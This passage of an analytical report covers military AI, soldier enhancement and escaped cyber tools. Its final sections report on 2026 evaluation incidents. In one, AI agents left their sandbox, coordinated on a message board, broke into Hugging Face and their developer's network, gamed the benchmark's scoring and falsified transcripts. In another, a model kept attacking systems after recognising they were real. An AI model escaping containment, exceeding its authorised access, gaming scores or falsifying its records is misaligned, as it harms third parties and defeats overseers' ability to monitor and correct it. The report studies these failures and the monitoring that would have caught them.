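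The officer may also become less alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. This finding is the strongest experimental support for Danzig's claim. If the less alert officer caught only 30% of the errors, approval would prevent 0.6 wrong strikes.

An officer who can replace the machine's judgement, rather than only approve or reject its proposals, can order a wrong strike that the machine did not propose. According to Kahn and colleagues, when the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, had rejected the identification. The 2003 Patriot missile shootdowns of friendly aircraft are a better-known case, in which people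 trusted a system too much. A rule that gives people the final word prevents only accidents caused by too much trust, and only if people use their authority.

Training and design may help people use AI well. Kahn and colleagues cite Romeo and Conti, who found that the most effective designs make users question the advice and check it independently. Simplistic or very demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A headset could, for example, show a soldier the thermal image alongside the AI's label, so the soldier can check the label against the image. Asking for the soldier's own opinion first is probably not enough, because Holbrook's volunteers gave theirs first and still changed it. The evidence on training is weaker, because none of these experiments randomly assigned people to receive training or not.

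Checking also takes time, which armies often use AI to save. Kahn and colleagues cite a report that in the war against Iran, the US military's Maven Smart System took minutes to give senior commanders information that used to take hours or days. Commanders could use that time to check targets more carefully or to attack more of them. If staff trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants because their procedures require it, the organisation is at fault, not a biased operator.

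*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes "human in the loop" as too vague. Some armed drones can switch between attacking with and without human permission, depending on the mission. An advisory system may influence a decision to kill without firing a weapon. A rule that only requires a human in the loop doesn't specify how much time and information that person gets.

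Combat crews might do better or worse than the volunteers. They train for months on the same equipment, may know its usual faults, and can correct one another. But they get tired and frightened, and have to follow orders. The West Point cadets risked nothing when they took a survey of about 12 minutes for a few bonus points in their course. The AI in that experiment was wrong half the time. But a system in service would probably make far fewer mistakes, which could make each one harder to notice.

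The volunteers also always received advice that they could accept or reject, so Kahn and colleagues could not test errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine has not alerted them. A soldier would face this danger if a headset misread their racing heart and showed fewer alerts as a result.

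## Trials of enhanced soldiers and of links between body and machine

In those experiments the machine only advised people. Human enhancement changes the person who has to judge the advice, and researchers have tested several forms of it on healthy people.

Stimulants are the simplest form of enhancement. Doctors prescribe the stimulant modafinil for narcolepsy, a disorder that makes people fall asleep during the day. According to *Fatigue in Aviation*, the drug seems to work by changing the levels of several chemical messengers in the brain, though the exact mechanism is unknown. *Stable interindividual differences in modafinil’s effect on vigilance during sleep deprivation* describes a trial with 11 military student pilots. Each stayed awake for 24 hours twice, once with two 200 mg doses of modafinil and once with a placebo. At 2 a.m. and 4 a.m., the pilots were less sleepy on modafinil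 and did better on a reaction-time test.

The researchers also calculated how much each pilot's reaction time improved, and whether the same pilots kept benefiting most. The intraclass correlation coefficient, which is close to 1 if differences between people are stable and close to 0 if they are mostly chance, was 0.90. The average effect is therefore a poor guide to what the drug will do for a particular pilot, but an earlier test of the same pilot may be a good one. Pilots may differ partly because those who suffer most from sleep loss have the most to gain. *Comparison of effects of modafinil and caffeine on fatigue-vulnerable and fatigue-resistant aircrew* (Wingelaar-Jagt, Wingelaar and colleagues, 2024) examined this question in a trial with 32 employees of the Dutch air force.

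Modafinil's benefit depends on how tired people are. *Fatigue in Aviation* notes that most of the studies that found improvements kept people awake for more than 40 hours, and that the drug may do little for people who have slept normally. Its half-life is about 12 to 15 hours, so pilots who take it at midnight still have about half of it in their blood the next afternoon, when they may need to sleep. *Sleep deprivation*, a medical review, says that repeated doses may not prevent a decline during long periods without sleep and could make people overconfident. Overconfidence is a particular problem if the army relies on soldiers to notice their own mistakes.

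The evidence for electrical brain stimulation is more mixed. In the most common form, electrodes on the scalp send a weak current through the brain, which makes nerve cells slightly more or less likely to fire. *A comparison of the effects of transcranial direct current stimulation and caffeine on vigilance and cognitive performance during extended wakefulness* (McIntire, McKinley and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial in which 30 people stayed awake for 30 hours. Ten received half an hour of stimulation, ten received caffeine gum, and ten received imitations of both. Stimulation preserved vigilance better than caffeine did, but the two improved reaction times about equally. Horvath, Forte and Carter (2015) pooled studies of single sessions in healthy people and found no reliable effect on thinking, though other researchers disputed their method.

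An exoskeleton is a frame worn on the body that supports a load or adds force to the wearer's movements. *Effects of a lower-body exoskeleton device on metabolic cost and gait biomechanics during load carriage* (Gregorczyk, Hasselquist and colleagues, 2010) reports a trial in which nine US Army volunteers walked on a treadmill with loads of 20, 40 and 55 kg. They used 60% more oxygen per kilogram of body weight with a prototype exoskeleton than without it. Per kilogram of total weight, including the load and the device, the increase was 41%. Mooney, Rouse and Herr (2014) later built a lighter, powered device that reduced the energy used to walk with 23 kg by about 8%. That reduction was measured on a treadmill and may not hold on mud, stairs or ground with ditches.

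### The US Army's headset

The best documented combination is the US Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), a headset Microsoft based on its HoloLens. The Pentagon's operational testing office, DOT&E, followed it for years. DOT&E's *Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS)*, from its annual report for 2022, describes a see-through display with thermal and low-light sensors, a computer worn on the body, a radio and three batteries. A wireless link sent the view from the rifle's sight to the display. The description mentions no AI, so the headset combined enhancement only with a network.

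In late 2019, soldiers tried a version of HoloLens 2 that Microsoft had not yet ruggedized, Janes reports. According to DOT&E's report for 2020, the headset helped squads navigate and understand what was happening around them. But soldiers found it harder to detect people with the low-light sensors as moonlight faded. In December 2020, the Pentagon nevertheless let the Army buy up to 10,000 headsets, provided it fixed the known problems and verified the fixes.

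The Army postponed the headset's main operational test to deal first with software crashes and a humidity-sensitive component, according to Janes. It also planned to narrow the display's field of view from 80 to 70 degrees. In an April 2022 audit, the DoD Inspector General acknowledged that Army testers had surveyed soldiers and used the answers to change the headset. But the auditors warned that the Army had too little feedback to know whether soldiers wanted it, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army may be wasting billions on high-tech goggles* (2022).

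The decisive trial took place at Fort Bragg in May and June 2022. An infantry company ran two 72-hour missions with version 1.0 of the headset and one with its existing equipment. Soldiers also fired live ammunition with both sets of equipment on three ranges, by day and by night. DOT&E found that the company was more successful with its existing equipment. On the range where soldiers moved and fired in pairs, they engaged targets more slowly and hit fewer of them with the headset.

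Most of the soldiers reported at least one physical symptom, such as headache, nausea, dizziness or eyestrain. More than 80% of those who felt discomfort had symptoms within three hours, on missions planned to last 72 hours (Stars and Stripes, 2022). Soldiers also complained that they couldn't tell friend from foe and had trouble shooting. An engineering version had met one of its reliability requirements in March, but version 1.0 did worse on the same measure in the longer demonstration.

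This trial came unusually close to comparing a combination with its parts. The existing equipment was Nett Warrior, a smartphone-like device that shows a map, and separate night-vision goggles, so soldiers had several of the same functions without the single display. The combination did worse, but the separate devices used different sensors, and soldiers had much more practice with them. Some of the headset's faults, such as the weak low-light sensor, would have been faults in any device. The nausea is more plausibly an interaction failure, because it arose from the display's effect on the wearer's body. DOT&E's public summary doesn't give enough detail to separate these causes, and it gives no hit rates.

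Microsoft and the Army then worked on two redesigns:

| Version | Main changes | Testing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | First version intended for issue to units | Company-sized demonstration in 2022 | In storage |
| 1.1 | Better low-light sensor and reliability | The maker's own tests of the changes; no operational test planned | In storage |
| 1.2 | Slimmer display with a counterweight | Trials with small groups, including two squads in August 2024 | More than 400 prototypes, which inform the successor |

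The U.S. Army meant version 1.2 to be the real product. It said in *IVAS’ Campaign of Learning Ensures Development, Production and Fielding Remain on Track* that it planned to field about 121,500 headsets and had already held more than 30 test events with soldiers. Version 1.0 cost $46,000 per headset, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army’s futuristic new goggles actually make soldiers less lethal* (2023). At that price, 121,500 would have cost about $5.6 billion.

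DOT&E noted in its report for 2024 that the trials of version 1.2 were not meant to reproduce realistic operating conditions. A realistic assessment was due in April 2025. But in February Microsoft asked to transfer the contract to Anduril, and in April the Army approved the transfer and cancelled the assessment, as DOT&E later reported. The Army also decided not to test, produce or field any version of IVAS again. As a result, DOT&E never established whether the redesign had cured the nausea or made soldiers better at their missions than the old equipment did.

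*Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026), from GAO, Congress's audit office, estimates the headset programme's cost at $1.8 billion. After three attempts since 2018, the programme had not delivered a usable capability, and nearly 10,000 headsets were going into storage, though the Army may use some for testing. A later GAO report, quoted in the Army Times (2026), calls them obsolete. The Army told Task & Purpose that version 1.2 had improved reliability and low-light performance enough but was "unaffordable to produce at scale". The improvements may be real, but the evidence for them comes from the Army's own trials.

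The transfer brought Anduril co-founder Palmer Luckey back to headsets, after he had sold his headset company, Oculus, to Meta in 2014. Bloomberg Government's *Meta Teams Up With Anduril to Make AI-Powered Military Products* (2025) reports that the two companies want to give soldiers enhanced perception and "intuitive control of autonomous platforms", such as drones. The Army is therefore adopting civilian headset technology for a second time, and this time the technology includes AI.

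Elbit America has joined Anduril and Rivet as a contractor on Soldier Borne Mission Command, the successor to IVAS. *Soldier Borne Mission Command system to be developed for U.S. Army* (Taylor, 2026) reports that Elbit America won a $120.5 million contract and that its partner Booz Allen Hamilton will develop software that includes AI for processing data. Anduril has tested equipment with the 75th Ranger Regiment, according to Defense Daily, and its upgraded model has a horizontal field of view almost 70% wider than before. Rivet's chief executive wants soldiers to be able to tell a drone in ordinary language to circle a target behind a hill, but The Vanguard USA's *Rivet pitches smart glasses for soldiers to direct AI agents* notes that the Army has announced no requirement for this. DOT&E plans to cover the new system in future reports, which could show whether it performs better than IVAS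 did in 2022.

In the IVAS programme, the Army and Microsoft failed to predict how well soldiers would perform with the headset, but the Army could stop the programme at any time. It found the problems before sending the headset into combat, though at great expense. A soldier who felt sick could also take the headset off.

### When body and software both adapt

A brain-computer interface is harder to set aside, particularly if it is inside the body. LaFleur, Cassady and colleagues (2013) trained five people to steer a small drone by imagining hand movements. A cap of electrodes recorded their brain signals, and software called a decoder translated the signals into commands. The best of the five reached 90.5% of the valid targets. The flights took place indoors, and a soldier who runs or clenches his jaw produces muscle signals that can drown out the much weaker brain signals.

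Implants pick up clearer signals but require surgery, and the people who have them in trials are mostly patients with paralysis, not healthy soldiers. In 2024, Neuralink, which makes such implants, reported that some of the electrode threads in its first patient had pulled out of the brain tissue after the operation, which made him less able to control a computer cursor. Neuralink changed the decoder and other software, and said he then did better than before. The company had not predicted how the tissue would behave, but it could still adjust the system through an update.

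A drug or an exoskeleton already makes prediction difficult because people react differently and change with practice. With a decoder, the software may be learning at the same time. Suppose a cursor lands 10 mm to the right of where the user wants it. The user corrects a share *a* of the error on the next attempt, and the decoder corrects a share *b*. If neither takes the other's correction into account, then:

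next error = (1 − a − b) × current error

If only the user adjusts and corrects the whole error, *a* is 1, *b* is 0 and the error disappears. It also disappears if only the decoder corrects it. But if both correct the whole error at once, the next error is −10 mm, so the cursor lands 10 mm to the left, then 10 mm to the right again, and keeps alternating. This is an interaction failure, because either correction alone would have removed the error.

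This instability can also be avoided. If the user and the decoder each correct half the error, the error disappears in one step, and a designer can let the decoder adjust slowly or only during calibration. But real users are less regular than the formula assumes. How quickly they adjust may change with tiredness, fear or a dose of modafinil, so a setting that was stable in the laboratory may not stay stable on a night patrol.

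A software update can improve a machine but make the combination of user and machine perform worse until the user relearns how to use it. If someone has learned to aim 10 mm to the left to compensate for an error, and the developer corrects the error, the user will then miss by 10 mm. A unit would therefore need time to practise after installing an update.

Updating other medical implants can carry a physical risk. In 2017, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved new software for about 465,000 Abbott pacemakers because attackers within radio range could have reprogrammed them. Experience with earlier updates suggested that about 0.003% of the devices might stop working completely, or about 14 devices if every patient had the update. Doctors and patients had to weigh this small known risk against the possibility of an attack.

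People who rely on an implant can lose the ability it gives them if its maker fails. *Their Bionic Eyes Are Now Obsolete and Unsupported* (Strickland and Harris, 2022) describes how this affected users of Second Sight's retinal implants, which gave more than 350 blind people a crude form of vision. The company stopped making the implants and in 2020 dismissed most of its staff when it ran short of money. Users were left with implants that perhaps nobody could repair. An army could demand the designs and a stock of spare parts in advance, but it would also need people who knew how to use them.

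### Interference with devices on or in the body

Security researchers have shown in a laboratory that brain-computer interfaces can leak private information. In *On the Feasibility of Side-Channel Attacks with Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Martinovic, Davies and colleagues (2012) describe showing volunteers images connected with private information, such as banks and digits, while a cheap consumer headset recorded their brain signals. The brain reacts differently to something a person recognises. The researchers used these reactions to reduce their uncertainty about the information by roughly 15% to 40% on average, compared with guessing. For a secret digit, that would be like narrowing ten equally likely values down to between four and seven. This is a long way from reading thoughts, and the volunteers cooperated by looking at the images.

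The attacks on muscle and brain signals that Ash and colleagues reviewed were also experiments, but they went further because they changed the command a machine received. In the pacemaker case, the devices were inside real patients, but the FDA knew of nobody harmed by an attack. A demonstrated weakness shows that an attack could work under the researchers' conditions, but not that anyone has a reason to carry it out or could get close enough to a moving soldier.

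The Army's headset lies between these cases, since testers looked for weaknesses in equipment that soldiers were using. In 2021, the Army assessed how an intruder might penetrate the system and then ran a test with soldiers to find cyber and electronic warfare vulnerabilities, according to DOT&E's report for that year. DOT&E later confirmed that the 2022 demonstration also identified such vulnerabilities. The details are in a classified annex, so the public cannot tell whether an attacker could have falsified the display or only interrupted the radio.

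### Consent, reversal and later health

Soldiers may not consent freely even when a trial is formally voluntary, because a commander's request can sound like an order, a refusal can harm a career, and they may not want to let their unit down. The problem is greatest when nobody knows the risks well, which is also when an army most needs volunteers. Whether a state may lawfully use a particular enhancement is a separate question.

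One relevant case involved a protective drug, not an enhancement in the strict sense. During the 1991 Gulf War, the US military gave troops pyridostigmine bromide pills to improve their chances of surviving a nerve agent. The FDA had not approved the pills for this purpose, but it allowed the military to give them without informed consent. An estimated 250,000 soldiers took them. Many veterans later developed chronic pain, exhaustion and memory problems. In 2008, a federal advisory committee concluded that the pills were one cause, but other reviewers considered the evidence too weak. Poor records of how many pills each soldier took made the dispute harder to settle.

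Some enhancements are also easier to reverse than others. A soldier can take off a headset or an exoskeleton in seconds. About 3% of a dose of modafinil is still in the body after 60 to 75 hours (five half-lives). Removing an implant may require surgery, which carries its own risks. A soldier who leaves the forces with an implant would depend on somebody to pay for repairs and security updates, perhaps for decades. Removing a device doesn't necessarily restore a person's earlier abilities, because someone who has relied on it for years may have lost the skill it replaced.

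Little is known for certain about long-term effects on healthy soldiers. A crossover trial such as the one with student pilots can show the effects during a night without sleep, but not after ten years of occasional use. The medical literature on modafinil is also inconsistent. *Sleep deprivation* states that long-term use shows no tendency to cause dependence, but lists potential for abuse among the drawbacks in the same passage. Studies of patients are an imperfect guide too, because a risk worth taking to treat narcolepsy may not be worth taking to stay awake on guard duty.

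### Small effects and missing trials

Some writers expect far more from enhancement than these trials support. Klerx (2025), in *Outlook into the future of warfare with innovation race regarding human enhancement*, writes that enhanced soldiers will carry heavier loads, move faster and make better decisions, so armies will have to redefine their tactics. He supports this with a model of two rival powers that divide their budgets between AI and human enhancement. Each power's payoff is the military advantage it gains if its lead in either field exceeds a threshold, minus the cost of its investments.

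The model assumes that spending on enhancement produces better soldiers, so it cannot be evidence that such spending works. Klerx even considers exponentially increasing returns realistic. If returns are so small that neither side's lead reaches the threshold, a rational power in the same model has no reason to spend anything on enhancement. The IVAS programme is closer to this case, at least so far. An exoskeleton that saves 8% of a soldier's energy, or a pill that helps mainly after a night without sleep, may be worth having, but neither would transform a battle.

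A device with small effects can still fail badly and unexpectedly when an army connects it to something else, but trials that combine AI, human enhancement and cyber technologies are rare. The student pilots took modafinil without an AI adviser, the West Point cadets had an adviser but no enhancement, and the soldiers at Fort Bragg had a network and a headset but apparently no AI model. None of these trials can show how a tired soldier on a stimulant would respond to AI advice that an intruder had falsified.

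One reason is the number of people such a trial would need. Testing a stimulant, an AI adviser and a cyberattack in every combination would require eight groups of soldiers, since each of the three can be present or absent. Suppose N soldiers are split equally among the groups, each takes part once, and individual results vary by the same amount σ in each group. The uncertainty (standard error) in the average effect of the stimulant is then 2σ/√N. The uncertainty in the additional effect that appears only when all three are combined is 8σ/√N, four times as large.

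Uncertainty falls with the square root of the number of participants, so researchers would need 16 times as many soldiers to detect a three-way effect of the same size. If 60 were enough to measure the stimulant's effect, the three-way effect would require 960, about as many as in a large infantry battalion. Testing each soldier under several conditions would reduce the number needed, but practice and tiredness would affect the results. An army can more easily test the few combinations it intends to issue, as the US Army did at Fort Bragg, and compare them with the equipment its soldiers already have.

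## Accidents and escapes in weapons, cyber tools and AI agents

During a trial, testers watch the equipment and can stop it when something goes wrong. In a war or on the open internet, the people in charge may notice a problem too late. There are well-documented cases of this with weapons, cyber tools and, since 2026, AI agents.

### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot is a US air defence system that combines a radar, missiles, communications links and software that classifies what the radar detects. The software applies rules that engineers wrote, so it isn't AI in the sense of a system that has learned from data. The designers automated much of the work because they expected attacks by several missiles at once, which would leave a crew very little time to respond. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

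The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. The Patriot's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria for such missiles were very broad, because they covered weapons from around the world and not only those Iraq was likely to have.
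- The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, was probably not working.
- The Patriot unit's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of what else was in the air.
- The crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the software.

The board thought the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft if the crew had waited. The crew's mistake looks like automation bias, but the army had trained them to act as they did.

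On 2 April, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misclassified as a ballistic missile. The launchers had been on standby, apparently as a precaution after the loss of the Tornado. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the crew to bring them to readiness but did not mean to fire. Because the system was in automatic mode, it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The misclassification was a fault, but the launch was an interaction failure, because the order and the automatic mode each worked as intended.

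The US Army, which deployed the system, could no longer predict what it would treat as a missile, and the crews had too little time to correct its mistakes. Part of the danger was already known. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the transponder system had performed poorly in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed the problem.

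The board also explained why a rare error was likely to occur. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in an area with some 60 Patriot units, so the radars could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. The two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 sorties. But the Patriot units engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, so two of their 11 targets, or about 18%, were friendly. Reporting only the first figure would make the system look much safer than reporting only the second.

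### Loitering munitions

A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then crashes into it. The Israeli Harpy, from the late 1980s, homes in on radar signals. Simmons-Edler and colleagues say that early models like this behave predictably because their tracking is simple. Newer models may use AI to recognise vehicles or people in camera images. The Russian Lancet, widely used in Ukraine, reportedly does this.

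Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts examined 24 loitering munitions in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023). They were concerned about their growing use against people and in towns, explosions that affect a wide area, and operators who formally approve an attack without understanding enough to judge it. Manufacturers generally say that a human stays in control, but outsiders can rarely check how a weapon works once it is in the field.

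The best-known incident is hard to verify. In 2021, a United Nations panel on Libya reported that drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, had hunted down retreating fighters, and that such weapons could attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say whether any Kargu-2 had chosen a target without an operator. The manufacturer said that an operator must approve each attack.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues expect AI-guided weapons to fail in unfamiliar places. If engineers train a weapon on images from many landscapes but test and adjust it only in Europe, it could do worse in a tropical climate, even if the training images included tropical ones. This is plausible, but they do not document a case in which this problem caused a loitering munition to hit the wrong target. The evidence for unpredictability is weaker here than for the Patriot, where two governments investigated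 specific deaths.

### Stuxnet

Stuxnet combined malicious software for Windows computers with code for the industrial controllers that ran centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially acknowledged making it. Its makers must have expected it to reach other computers, because it checked for a particular arrangement of equipment before doing any damage. They also gave it an expiry date.

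A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010 while helping a customer in Iran. By late September, the American security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. In 2012, David Sanger of the New York Times reported, citing unnamed officials, that a programming error had let Stuxnet leave Natanz on an engineer's computer. Symantec's analysis makes the spread look less accidental, because Stuxnet's makers had designed it to copy itself between computers and had released it at five organisations in Iran.

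Either way, the makers could no longer recall Stuxnet, and they lost the secrecy it depended on. Researchers took the code apart and published what they found, which gave other attackers ideas for their own software. Security companies and the expiry date eventually ended the spread. Stuxnet was the most carefully designed of the cyber cases. Its limits on spread failed, but its limits on damage seem to have worked, since nobody has reported that it damaged machinery outside Iran.

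### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

EternalBlue was a tool that the US National Security Agency (NSA) used to break into Windows computers through a flaw unknown to Microsoft. According to the Washington Post (2017), the agency used it for more than five years, and some officials worried about what would happen if it leaked. After the NSA learned of the theft, Microsoft received a warning and released a patch in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April.

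In May, attackers combined it with ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files and demands payment. The result, WannaCry, infected about 200,000 computers in more than 100 countries and disrupted a third of the hospital trusts in England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. A British security researcher largely stopped it within hours by registering a web address he had found in its code, without knowing beforehand that this would work.

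NotPetya followed in June. The attackers, whom the same two governments identified as the Russian military, distributed it through an update to Ukrainian accounting software. It used stolen passwords as well as EternalBlue, so it could also spread to computers that had Microsoft's patch. It destroyed data across Ukraine, but also at the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and the Russian oil company Rosneft.

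The damage estimates vary in reliability. Cyence, a company that models cyber risks, put WannaCry's worldwide cost at about $4 billion. The UK health department estimated the cost to the National Health Service at £92 million, most of it for computer work after the attack. A former White House adviser confirmed to Wired magazine that an official assessment put NotPetya's damage at more than $10 billion, but the government did not publish the calculation. Maersk told investors that it had lost up to $300 million from NotPetya. A single company's figure is more reliable than a global total because the company can count its own lost business and replacement computers.

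The NSA had developed and used EternalBlue, but it lost the ability to recall it. Microsoft could still patch Windows but couldn't make every customer install the patch. It is less clear whether the Russian military lost control of NotPetya. It did if it wanted to hurt only Ukraine, but if it didn't care who else suffered, it was reckless and need not have lost control.

### Escaped malware as a normal accident

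A 2023 journal article uses Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents to explain why the effects of such attacks spread so far. Its author studied large incidents and interviewed 14 specialists from four countries and the European Cybercrime Centre. The author looked for complex interactions and tight coupling at three levels.

Hospitals and power companies often run new software on top of old systems that nobody fully understands and that they can't easily switch off to replace. Some English hospital computers still used Windows XP in 2017, although Microsoft had ended regular support for it.

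The second is organisation. As one interviewee said, each specialist knows one part and nobody sees the whole. When criminals attacked the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline in 2021, they reached only its office network, but the company couldn't operate the pipeline without that network.

The third level is the supply chain. Also in 2021, criminals attacked fewer than 60 customers of Kaseya, whose software manages other companies' computers. Many of these customers provided services to others, so the attack affected more than 1,000 companies. The Swedish supermarket chain Coop could not take payments and closed its 800 shops for almost a week.

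The article concludes that, even after careful testing, an attacker may find it almost impossible to predict the total effect of disturbing one part of such a system. This conclusion contradicts the belief, apparently common in armed forces, that enough testing makes a cyber weapon precise. A state that meant to cause a minor disruption might therefore cause a serious one, and the victim might respond with conventional weapons.

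The theory explains what happened to the victims better than what happened to the attackers. Kaseya's attackers wanted their software to reach as many companies as possible, so they didn't lose control of it. One interviewee suspected that WannaCry's makers had meant to attack a single organisation and made a mistake in the code, but this is a guess. The article also examines only large incidents and doesn't compare them with cyber operations that stayed within their limits, so it cannot show how often effects spread by accident. It does not claim that a catastrophe is likely, only that unintended effects are more likely than people tend to assume.

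### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The 2026 cases combined AI directly with cyber capabilities. They were civilian tests in which the companies examined what their own models could do, so the companies were both developer and deployer.

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company expected each agent to work alone in an isolated virtual computer without internet access. OpenAI did not apply all the safeguards it uses for customers, because it wanted to measure the models' full ability.

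Some agents nevertheless reached the internet and set up a message board to communicate with one another. From 11 to 13 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran commands on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets apparently linked to ExploitGym or a similar test, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents also attacked OpenAI's own network and gained administrator access to a research cluster.

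OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

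Of these cases, this is the clearest example of a combination doing something its parts probably could not. Wijk and colleagues judge that the group reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Some agents, for instance, risked failing their own task to gather information for the rest. The judgement seems reasonable, but nobody tested it by running the same tasks without the message board.

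Several harmless-looking features contributed. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents rarely gave up. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, and these made up 93% of the tasks mentioned on the message board. OpenAI had also trained models to cooperate when a task called for it, and suspects that the habit carried over to tasks that did not call for it.

Breaking into Hugging Face also failed to improve the agents' scores. Most agents already had the right flag, which they had worked out by cheating. They had read the benchmark's published description and expected the scoring program to check how they had obtained the flag as well, but OpenAI's version made no such check. Hugging Face thought the agents were looking for reference solutions, whereas Wijk and colleagues think they were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked.

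Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and reported it to the police. It knew that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it but not who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July. The company connected the activity to Hugging Face the next day and admitted its involvement on 21 July. Hugging Face's chief executive then said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. Danzig had worried that a victim could not tell an AI accident from an attack, and for five days Hugging Face could not. These two companies had no reason to fight, but hostile governments in the same position might act before they learned the cause.

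OpenAI began stopping the test runs on the day of the alert. It later locked away the main model and delayed some of its training. It could have stopped the agents at any time, but it did not know about the break-in until the alert, eight days after the break-in began. The hours to detect therefore made up nearly all the delay in the formula for harm given earlier. By the morning of 12 July, the runs of many agents, including the main coordinators, had already ended on their own.

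In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed an agent using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity overloaded a shared software store, and the security team rebuilt it, incidentally erasing the messages. The people in charge of that response did not know what the first team had seen, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) sums up OpenAI's technical report by saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

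The independent investigation has limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which agreed the questions with them in advance and could remove confidential information from their report. They had no access to the main model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. About 7% of the transcripts contained entries that agents had falsified, apparently as small experiments. Investigators who rely on such records may first have to determine whether the agents altered them.

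### Anthropic's three breaches

The news about OpenAI led Anthropic, a rival company, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations. The earliest of the six runs was in April.

Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the test environment, provided by an outside partner, Irregular, was connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between the two companies. The models' task was to find a flag by breaking into a fictional company's computers, and they mistook the real computers they came across for part of the exercise. The three models behaved differently when they saw signs that the computers were real.

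| Model | What it reached | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | One organisation's credentials and a database with several hundred rows of real data, over four runs | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, but continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 15 real systems, through a harmful software package it had published, and then more of one security company's infrastructure | Considered the possibility, but concluded that it was in a simulation |
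| Internal research model | One company's web application, after scanning about 9,000 targets | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

The newest model behaved best, though it still went further than Anthropic would have liked before it stopped. Anthropic rightly warns against reading much into the comparison, because each model had a different task.

Anthropic halted its cyber tests on 23 July, the first day of the review, and informed the affected organisations four days later. The two it could reach had not noticed anything. Anthropic could no longer predict what its models would do or, in the case of Mythos 5, withdraw what the model had released. The public registry where Mythos 5 had placed the package limited the harm by removing it after about an hour, through its own security checks.

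Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. Few other figures in these cases have a proper denominator, but this one is not a general failure rate. Four of the six runs used the same task and affected the same organisation, so they are hardly independent. Anthropic also selected runs in which a model could have reached the internet, and does not say how many had an open connection. If only 1,000 did, the rate among those would be 0.6%.

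### Ordinary mistakes as an explanation

All these cases involve mistakes that have little to do with new technology. The Patriot unit lacked its communications equipment, and the hospitals hit by WannaCry had not installed Microsoft's patch. The UK's National Audit Office concluded that basic computer security could have protected the health service. On this reading, better management would have prevented the accidents, and a theory of unpredictable combinations is not needed to explain them.

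Anthropic takes roughly this view of its own case, which it considers closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' values. The models had received false information and acted on it, "arguably reasonably". Clearer instructions about which systems were off limits would probably have kept them away from the internet. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming a setting it can change rather than the product it sells, but the facts it reports fit the explanation, at least for the two models that did not knowingly continue.

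California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, went further when he sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" and the predictable result of a culture that puts growth before safety. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that organisations call a disaster unforeseeable when their own staff had seen the danger. No court has tested the state's allegations.

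Some of OpenAI's findings support the Attorney General. The company was already using software to monitor its models' written reasoning, but not on these tests. OpenAI says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In a later test, the models' tendency to attack computer infrastructure fell more than 100-fold when OpenAI ran them with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT customers get.

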